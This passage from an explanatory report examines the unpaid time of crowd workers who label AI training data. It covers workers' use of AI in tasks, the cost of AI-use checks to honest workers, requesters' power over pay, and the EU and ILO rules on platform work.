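Requesters can learn from workers' disagreement if they ask about it. Hartmann's instructions told participants to label "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone", but many chose the generic category. Hartmann had participants explain their first ten answers, and their comments revealed an inconsistency in the categories, so Hartmann decided to revise them. Hartmann paid the Prolific workers by the hour, so writing comments did not lower their wage, but under a piece rate it would have been unpaid work. *The Problems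 with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how 52 requesters hire and deal with workers, notes that the people who label data know it best but are often excluded from discussions about it.

### Who stays to label the data

Unpaid tests and searching could affect the data by changing who does the work. There is good evidence that labels for subjective material depend on who assigns them. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which student annotators consistently saw less aggression than community members did. They also cite a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

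There is much less evidence about who leaves because of unpaid time. People with savings or another income can more easily take an unpaid test that may not lead to paid work, so a platform with long tests might lose its poorest applicants. But people with good alternatives have the least reason to accept unpaid hours, so they might leave first. Without data on who quits and why, it is impossible to say which effect is larger.

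Losing workers does not always harm quality, since those who gave up the harder task in Kummerfeld's test were probably the ones who doubted they could do it. But Kummerfeld warns that choosing workers by a first paid task can bias the sample, which matters most for subjective questions. With enough answers, a requester could correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

Other barriers would remain even if every minute were paid. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable.

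They also cite a finding that volunteers were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data, which could suggest that payment attracts the wrong people. But elsewhere in the review they attribute the same figure to people with direct experience of the subject. If the volunteers had that experience, their accuracy may have had little to do with working for free.

### Workers who paste in AI answers

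In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise a text. They based this on a classifier and on records of what workers typed. Newer figures vary widely between platforms.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes and anything they copied or pasted. They suspected people of using AI if they admitted it, if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or if they pasted in text at least once for every open question. On a five-minute survey, they suspected 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap.

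All participants had approval rates above 98%, but on Mechanical Turk, at least, a rate that high no longer meant that a person had written their own answers.

Unpaid time is a poor explanation for the tenfold difference in AI use between Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In the 2017 survey by Berg and colleagues, it lowered wages about equally on Prolific and for Americans on Mechanical Turk, and this would have to have changed greatly since then to account for the difference. Organised fraud is another possible cause, since 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses and none of the Prolific participants did.

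Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes to finish, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not significant. They may have left the survey open while doing other tasks, so AI may still have saved them effort. When Xu and Malkin doubled the survey's length on Prolific, the share of suspected users did not rise (2% compared with 8%). When they asked participants not to use AI, they found no suspected users.

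Suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words about how drone operators should handle their data, while other participants wrote 12. Their answers covered more points but resembled each other more, and only 11.1% asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. A model trained on such answers would misrepresent what people want, because another model had partly written them.

For tasks with a right answer, answers pasted from an AI model may be more accurate than a worker's own. In Hartmann's comparison, the best model labelled 94.5% of the uses of "they" correctly, better than all but one of the 73 people. A worker who had secretly used it would have raised the quality of the dataset. But the requester could have used the model directly for much less money, and would be wrong to treat the worker's answers as an independent human check on the model.

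*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed AI had written. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

### What the checks cost honest workers

The two signs of AI use that the 44 researchers mentioned most often were writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of them. Both signs are unreliable. Skilled workers are also fast, and the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slow. An honest worker may also use software to correct their grammar. Yet 17 of the 44 researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment.

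How many honest workers such checks hit depends on how common AI use is. The table assumes a check that catches 80% of AI answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, applied to 1,000 submissions on a platform like Prolific and on one like Mechanical Turk in its last years:

| | 8% use AI | 84% use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers flagged | 64 | 672 |
| Honest answers flagged | 46 | 8 |
| Honest share of flagged answers | 42% | 1% |

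The check is least fair on the platform where workers are most honest. An honest worker who does 20 tasks with this check has a 64% chance of being falsely accused at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the requester rejects the work as a result, the worker loses the payment and, where requesters demand a 99% approval rate, needs 99 approved tasks to make up for the rejection.

Some precautions can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a separate group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. A ban on pasting also forces honest people who draft their answers in another program to retype them.

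Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers who had said they were skilled in English. The reason was inattention and low accuracy, not AI use, so the figure is not a measure of cheating. The method guaranteed a large loss because it first dropped everyone who scored below chance on a few questions that required looking up the original discussion, and then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Among these workers and seven local students, it kept 20 of 48 people, so about 40 must have passed the attention check and only about eight failed it.

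Honest people could fail even that check. Each participant answered four such questions with three possible answers each, so scoring below chance meant getting at most one right. A worker who was right 69% of the time, the average for crowd workers in the study, would score that low by bad luck in about 9% of cases.

Hartmann paid everyone, so the university rather than the workers covered the increase in the cost of 100 usable labels, from $40.98 to $93.33. A requester who rejected the 23 workers would have left them with about 23 hours of unpaid work, worth £345 at Hartmann's rate. The requester would also have had less reason to write a clearer task or test the check before using it.

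### An experiment that would test the link

No study seems to have measured both crowd workers' unpaid time and the quality of their labels. Toxtli and colleagues timed the unpaid work without grading the tasks, and Ho and colleagues graded tasks without timing what workers did between them. So there is no direct evidence that unpaid time makes training data worse, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

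An experiment could settle much of this by assigning workers at random to four groups. All of them would label the same material for several weeks. Each task would take about five minutes, and in two groups workers would wait 2½ minutes for the next one:

| Group | Waiting per task | Price per task | Pay for waiting | All-time wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | None | $1.00 | None needed | $12 |
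| Unpaid waiting | 2½ minutes | $1.00 | None | $8 |
| Paid waiting | 2½ minutes | $1.00 | 50 cents | $12 |
| Lower price | None | 67 cents | None needed | $8 |

If workers with unpaid waiting did worse than those with paid waiting, the missing pay would be the cause. Comparing steady work with paid waiting would show the effect of the interruptions. Workers with unpaid waiting and workers on the lower price would earn the same per hour, so a difference between them would come from the waiting, not low pay. The arithmetic on searching suggests that the unpaid-waiting group might even be more accurate than the lower-price group, because its members would gain less by rushing.

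Half the tasks should have known answers and half should call for subjective judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive. On the subjective tasks, the researchers would look at whether unpaid waiting makes workers less willing to give unusual answers. With the workers' consent, they would need to record pasted text and work on other sites during the waits. They would also have to track everyone who quit, since a group could look more accurate only because its weaker members had left.

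The sample would have to be large. Ho and colleagues had about 167 workers in each group and could only just detect a difference of 1.3 mistakes in 20. Four groups of that size would need nearly 670 people, and detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many, or about 2,700.

A company that sells AI training data could get a first answer more cheaply if it already tracks its workers' time and scores their work. It could compare each worker's accuracy in weeks with long unpaid waits to their accuracy in weeks with steady work. This would remove the effect of lasting differences in skill, but not the effect of a project that is both harder and slower to supply tasks.

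## Whether the pay is fair and how unpaid time could be paid

Defenders and critics of crowd work disagree more about what the wage figures mean than about the figures themselves. Defenders argue that nobody has to accept a task and that workers value choosing their own hours. They add that experienced workers know how much searching the work involves and continue only if the pay covers it, so the price already includes the search time. Critics reply that requesters set the prices, that workers cannot see the unpaid time before they accept a task, and that people who need the money cannot hold out for higher pay.

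### Do workers knowingly accept the unpaid time?

Workers know that some of their time is unpaid, and the participants in Toxtli and colleagues' study probably overestimated how much. But few workers seem to calculate an hourly wage that includes it. Most of the American data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had never calculated their pay with waiting time included.

Knowing the average also does little to help a worker with a single task. A worker who accepts a 50-cent task cannot tell whether finding the next task will take one minute or thirty, or whether the requester will reject the work.

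The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that people who keep doing the work must prefer it to their alternatives. Raymond and colleagues' Egyptian respondents earned slightly more per hour than the study's figure for the average Egyptian worker. Yet a trade can benefit both sides and still give one of them nearly all the gain. If a label is worth a dollar to a developer and a worker would produce it for five cents, any price in between benefits both, and the worker's freedom to refuse does not settle which price is fair. People who think pay is fair when it beats the local alternatives will accept prices that people who want equal pay for equal work will reject. More data on unpaid minutes would not settle that disagreement, but researchers can measure how far requesters can push the price down.

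### How much power requesters have over pay

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) measures monopsony on Mechanical Turk, which is the power of a buyer of labour to set its price. It uses the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the amount of labour workers offer a requester changes when the requester changes the pay by 1%. In a highly competitive market this number is large, because workers leave a requester who pays slightly less than the others.

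The researchers estimated the elasticity of labour supply from a large set of tasks posted on the site, and again from five earlier experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave around 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work.

A standard model shows what such a requester could do. To get more work, the requester has to raise the price of every task, not just the extra ones. With a price *w* and an elasticity *e*, one more task costs *w* × (1 + 1 ÷ *e*). The requester makes the most profit by buying until this cost equals the task's value *v*, so

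*w* = *v* × *e* ÷ (1 + *e*).

With an elasticity of 0.1, the price is about 9% of the value, while with an elasticity of 10 it would be 91%. Requesters may have paid more than 9%, since many were academics who were not trying to make a profit, and outsiders do not know what a label is worth to the buyer. The estimate shows that competition for workers did little to keep prices up, but it does not measure how much anyone underpaid.

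In an experiment reported in *Running Out of Time* (Yin, Suri and Gray, 2018), workers could do up to 100 short tasks with a one-minute time limit. Those paid 5 cents a task did 72.5 on average, and those paid 3 cents did 59.4. Cutting pay by 40% therefore reduced the work done by 18%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4, higher than 0.1 but still low. This may understate the response to pay, because nobody could do more than 100 tasks and the averages leave out people who never started.

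Unpaid searching could be part of the cause of low pay, whether there are few requesters or many. Critics often blame a small number of large requesters instead. Suppose a typical task pays 50 cents for five minutes' work and takes 2½ minutes to find. Counting the search, the worker earns $4 an hour, or 6.7 cents a minute. Once the worker has found a five-minute task, it is worth doing for anything above 33 cents, because refusing it means another unpaid search. Requesters can therefore offer a third less than the usual price and still find takers. Workers gain even less by refusing when searches take longer.

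This weakens the claim that prices already include unpaid time. In a competitive market, workers would demand higher prices to compensate for more searching, but in this example more searching reduces the lowest price they will accept. Dube and colleagues did not test this explanation, and workers may also respond weakly to pay for other reasons, such as enjoying some tasks more than others.

If requesters do have this much power, a minimum price could raise wages without reducing the amount of work, provided it stayed below what the tasks were worth to them. That condition has become harder to meet because requesters in 2026 can give many labelling tasks to an AI model instead. Estimates of how workers respond to pay don't show how many requesters would switch if prices rose.

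### What control over time is worth

Yin and colleagues designed their experiments to measure flexibility, the benefit that defenders of crowd work mention most. They could not control when tasks appeared on the market, so they studied the smaller freedom that a task's time limit gives workers. They had heard that requesters often doubled or tripled their own time estimate to set this limit, or left it at the site's default of one hour.

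In the first experiment, 1,999 workers signed up and 1,379 accepted at least one task. Each task paid 5 cents for deciding whether a customer review was positive or negative, which took less than 30 seconds on average. The researchers randomly assigned workers a time limit of one minute, one hour or one day, and told half of them how long the task usually took.

| Time limit | Average time in the queue | Average time with the task open |
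|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.03 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 1 hour | 17 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 1 day | 254 seconds | 66 seconds |

Workers with longer limits also took fewer breaks between tasks, presumably because they could rest during a task. Most workers changed their behaviour little, and accuracy did not fall. With a limit of one day, about 10% of workers had an average queue time above two minutes. Workers who spent many hours on the site made the most use of the longer limits.

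The second experiment estimated how much the time limit was worth to workers in money. Its 1,079 workers were paid 3, 4 or 5 cents a task and had either a minute or a day to finish each one. The table shows the average number of tasks they submitted, out of a possible 100.

| Price per task | 1-minute limit | 1-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 59.4 | 65.9 |
| 4 cents | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| 5 cents | 72.5 | 76.6 |

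The researchers fitted a statistical model to these numbers. For a 4-cent task with a one-minute limit, one extra cent brought in 5.76 more tasks per worker. Extending the limit to a day brought in 7.02 more. The longer limit was therefore worth as much as a pay rise of

7.02 ÷ 5.76 = 1.22 cents a task.

The 1.22 cents comes to $2.32 an hour if we use the 18.9 seconds that workers with the short limit spent on a task. It comes to $0.86 an hour if we use the 51.2 seconds that workers with the long limit spent, though some of that time was probably rest. Either way, it is about 30% of a 4-cent price.

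Workers varied widely around the average. Dividing the model's effect of the longer limit by its effect of one extra cent gives a rough value of the longer limit for each group. It is zero for people who spent up to ten hours a week on the site, about 1.1 cents for those with 11 to 30 hours, and about 3.2 cents for those with more than 30, who would have given up most of a 4-cent price for it.

These results partly support both sides. Workers value control over their time, so a wage comparison that ignores it understates what the work is worth to them. But on Mechanical Turk they often did not have that control, and those who depended on the site missed it most. Adding the full $2.32 to the plugin study's median all-time wage of $2.83 gives $5.15, which is still below the American minimum wage. Yin and colleagues did not measure the value of choosing which days to work or of working from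 home, which could be much higher for a parent or someone with an illness.

### Correcting a price for unpaid time

A requester who wants workers to earn a certain wage for all their time can rearrange the equation for the all-time wage:

task rate = target wage ÷ (1 − unpaid share).

The table applies this to the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

| Unpaid share | Task rate per hour | Price of a five-minute task |
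|---|---|---|
| None | $7.25 | 60 cents |
| 20% | $9.06 | 76 cents |
| 25% | $9.67 | 81 cents |
| One third | $10.88 | 91 cents |
| 50% | $14.50 | $1.21 |

If a quarter of a worker's time is unpaid, a requester has to pay $9.67 per paid hour for the worker to earn $7.25 an hour overall. Adding 25% to $7.25 is an easy mistake, and it gives only $9.06, which leaves the worker with $6.80 an hour. The ILO would count the same unpaid time as 20 minutes per paid hour, and a requester who starts from that figure adds a third and gets $9.67.

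One rate cannot suit every worker, because the share of their time that is unpaid differs. At $9.67 an hour, workers with the 19.8% unpaid share that Toxtli and colleagues found among Masters would earn $7.75 an hour overall, while non-Masters, with 42.5%, would earn $5.56. Non-Masters would need a rate of $12.61 to earn $7.25 overall. People who work more slowly than the requester assumed would also fall short.

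No single requester causes all of a worker's unpaid time or can make up for it alone. Suppose a worker has six paid hours at $5 and two unpaid hours, which comes to $3.75 an hour over all eight. If the requester behind one of the six paid hours pays $9.67, this wage rises to $4.33. It reaches $7.25 only if all the requesters pay the higher rate. The formula also charges all requesters equally, although one with a batch that keeps someone busy all afternoon causes much less searching than one with a single two-minute survey. Requesters could instead ask workers how long they spent finding the task and reading about it, and pay for that time, but workers would have a reason to exaggerate.

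The third difficulty comes from first-come allocation, because a better-paid task attracts more watchers. Imagine that workers can earn $6 an hour overall from ordinary tasks, and that a requester offers ten-minute tasks at $7.25 an hour. It is worth waiting up to about two minutes for one of them. If the requester raises the rate to $10.88, it is worth waiting eight minutes. If enough people wait that long, they earn

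$10.88 × 10 ÷ (10 + 8.13) = $6.00 an hour,

the same as before, and their unpaid share on these tasks rises from 17% to 45%. This is the worst case. Workers with alerts can do other tasks while they wait, and many never hear of the better task. But a requester who raises the price without changing who can claim the task may pay partly for more waiting.

Yin and colleagues avoided this problem, though for a different purpose. They paid workers 20 cents to sign up, then gave each one access to a batch of 100 tasks that stayed open for 24 hours, so nobody had to hurry to claim them.

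New York City law requires ride-hailing companies to account for the time drivers spend without a passenger. Subasinghe's *Making Gig Work Pay* lists the city among places that have extended pay protection to platform workers who are not employees. Since 2019, the city's minimum pay for drivers has divided the rate for a trip's time and distance by the share of time that drivers have a passenger, initially 58%. The rule covers all the large companies, so a driver's pay does not depend on one generous firm. Uber and Lyft responded by limiting when drivers could log in, which cut unpaid waiting but also shut some people out of work. A similar rule for crowd work would probably lead platforms to admit fewer workers too.

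### Remedies and the time they save

Researchers and platforms have proposed or tried other remedies, and most of them affect only one kind of unpaid time.

| Remedy | Unpaid time it affects | Tested effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic top-ups | None directly | Software can survey workers and pay bonuses |
| Predicting a task's pay | Previews, returned tasks | Rough predictions for about 70% of tasks |
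| Coaching by high earners | Choosing tasks | New workers earned more over two weeks |
| Assigning tasks | Searching, but not waiting | No controlled test known |
| Paid waiting pools | Waiting | Workers responded within seconds, for very low pay |
| Longer deadlines | Timeouts | More work, no loss of accuracy |
| Paid screening | Entry tests | No controlled test known |
| Appeals | Rejected work | No controlled test known |

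In *Fair Work* (2019), which has no connection to the Fairwork project, Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein describe a line of code that requesters can add to a task. The software asks workers how long the task took, combines their answers and pays everyone a bonus if the price falls short of the minimum wage. If a 50-cent task takes ten minutes, for example, a top-up to $7.25 an hour adds 71 cents. The bonus makes up for requesters underestimating how long a task takes, including the time needed to read the instructions, but it doesn't cover time spent searching for tasks. If a quarter of a worker's time is unpaid, they would still earn only $5.44 an hour overall, unless the requester set the target at $9.67. The system also depends on requesters choosing to install the code, which the lowest-paying ones have the least reason to do.

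Other tools help workers find better tasks. *TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) predicts a task's hourly wage before anyone accepts it. The researchers trained it on 9,155 records from 84 workers, and its prediction was within 75% of the true wage for 69.6% of the tasks they tested. That margin is wide, since a task that pays $4 an hour could be predicted to pay anything from $1 to $7. In the plugin study, previews and returned tasks took the typical worker about 5 of the 33 unpaid minutes a day. Even perfect predictions could save no more than that unless they shortened the search for tasks.

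In *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020), Savage, Chiang and colleagues identified a simple rule that high earners used to interpret information about tasks and requesters. New workers who were asked to follow it for two weeks earned more than other newcomers, which suggests that inexperience accounts for some of the low pay. But good tasks were limited, so part of the gain may have come at other workers' expense, and the gain would shrink if everyone learned the rule.

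Assigning tasks to workers would address the largest kind of unpaid time. If the typical participant in the plugin study had not spent 11 minutes on hypervigilance, the unpaid share would have dropped from 33% to 25%. But workers may then spend unpaid time waiting for tasks instead of searching for them, as happened at MobileWorks.

A platform could pay workers for time spent waiting. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid Mechanical Turk workers a small fee to stay available and respond to an alert. The aim was to make software that relies on people fast enough for interactive use, and the method gathered a group in about two seconds. But the fee was about half a cent a minute, or 30 cents an hour, compared with 12 cents a minute at the minimum wage. If workers waited one hour for every three they worked, paying for the waiting in full would cost as much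 as the correction formula does at a 25% share. The money would go to those who had waited, though, and whoever ran the pool of waiting workers would have a reason to keep it no larger than necessary.

Longer deadlines cost the requester much less and are the best tested of these remedies. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, workers with a day per task submitted 1.4% more tasks than those with shorter deadlines in the first experiment, a marginally significant difference, and about 11% more in the second. The delay for the requester was short, averaging just over five minutes from acceptance to submission.

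The experiments are weaker evidence that longer limits reduce lost work. In the first one, workers with a one-minute limit accepted about 86 tasks and submitted about 80, according to the researchers' models. With a one-day limit, they accepted about 88 and submitted about 82, so about six went unsubmitted in both cases. Nearly everyone could finish the task within a minute, so probably few of these were timeouts. A longer limit should help more with hour-long tasks or full queues, but nobody seems to have tested that. Workers in the experiment also could not hoard tasks at anyone else's expense, as they could on the open market.

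Screening is a known kind of unpaid time that platforms could pay for. Yin and colleagues spent about $400 on sign-up questions for 1,999 people, or 29 cents for each person who went on to do a task. Tests on AI training platforms are longer, so paying for them would cost more. If a one-hour test pays $15 and one applicant in four passes, the platform spends $60 per accepted worker. Spread over 60 hours of work, that adds $1 to the hourly cost, but on a six-hour project it adds $10. Paying would therefore give platforms a reason to shorten the tests and invite only as many people as they need, though it might also attract people who only want the test fee.

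Appeals against rejected work would reduce unpaid time only slightly on a site like Mechanical Turk, where rejected tasks took up less than 1% of the working time that Hara and colleagues could check. Writing an appeal is also unpaid work, though a single appeal against a mass rejection would be more worthwhile.

### The European Union's directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would help some workers by changing their legal status. *Zero for 27* (2026), a newsletter essay by Thoughts of European, explains that the Directive's centrepiece is a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers who become employees are entitled to the minimum wage in countries that have one. The Directive itself sets no minimum rate and does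 not require platforms to pay for waiting.

Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). A day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready and found that about half of the other 24 states were still debating legislation. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). In the remaining countries, workers generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company until their parliament acts.

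The Directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, but the presumption would probably help some crowd workers more than others. On a market like Mechanical Turk, requesters set the prices and judged the work, and workers picked their own tasks, so the platform could argue that it controlled little. A company such as Outlier assigns projects, times the work and suspends accounts, which looks much more like direction and control. The Directive applies only to work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect a worker in Kenya who labels images for a French company.

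The rules on software that assigns work or makes decisions about workers would still give some protection to people who remain self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about such systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions. These rights could help a self-employed labeller whose account has disappeared or who wants to know why tasks have stopped arriving, but the labeller would still not be paid for the weeks of waiting.

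### The ILO convention

The ILO adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The definition of a platform worker in Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies regardless of employment status and whether or not the work is done online. Human Rights Watch gives data labelling as an example of work the treaty covers.

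Some sites could still fall outside the Convention. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, concludes from the negotiating record that the definition excludes simple job boards. De Stefano, a law professor who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, would count a site as a platform if it structures payment, matching or ratings. Mechanical Turk processed payments and filtered workers by approval rate, so a similar site would probably count as a platform. After consulting employers and unions, states may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature arise".

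The Convention does not mention waiting time. It defines pay as the amount due under national law, a collective agreement or a contract "in exchange for the work performed". If a platform's contract promises pay only for approved tasks, the obligation to pay in full and on time covers only those tasks. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, if their country has one, but Article 10 obliges governments only to consider extending that protection to the self-employed.

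The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2025) had wanted more. It argued that pay should mean "labour income for all time worked", including periods when workers are at a platform's disposal. Fairwork (2025) asked in a policy brief for a definition of working time that included standby and active waiting. A companion Recommendation, which would have given governments more detailed but non-binding guidance, had a draft section on pay and working time, but the negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

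Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, thinks older treaties fill the gap. Two earlier ILO conventions define hours of work as the time employees are at the employer's disposal, and the ILO's Committee of Experts has said that employees must be paid for it. Governments that apply the minimum wage to platform employees would therefore have to count waiting time, and those considering a minimum for the self-employed would have to consider it too.

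This argument is a good one for employees, but it is harder to apply to self-employed crowd workers, who have no employer to be at the disposal of. Workers may also watch several platforms at once, and it is unclear which should pay for that hour. Fairwork foresaw this problem in its brief and asked that governments be able to regulate working time for people who use several applications at the same time.

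Other articles could help self-employed workers get paid for work they have already done. Platforms will have to give them clear information about their pay and any deductions. If an automated system causes a payment to be withheld or an account to be suspended, workers can ask for a review, which De Stefano reads as requiring a person who can reverse the decision. This right would not cover tasks that requesters reject personally, which would exclude many rejections on a site like Mechanical Turk. A platform could also argue that no payment is due for rejected work under its terms. Workers would then need the more general right to fair and accessible dispute resolution in Article 21.

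The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect twelve months after the first two ratify. It therefore cannot apply anywhere before June 2027, and the American vote makes early ratification by the United States unlikely. But a ratifying country has to apply it to platform workers in its own territory, so Kenya or the Philippines could protect people who label data for a company in San Francisco.

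Such workers would still have to enforce their rights. Platforms' standard terms may send disputes to a distant court under foreign law, where it would make no sense to pursue a $30 claim. The Convention provides only that the law of the worker's country should "preferably" apply. De Stefano argues that this provision and the right to accessible remedies should together stop platforms from using such clauses to prevent workers from bringing small claims. No court has yet had the chance to rule on this argument.
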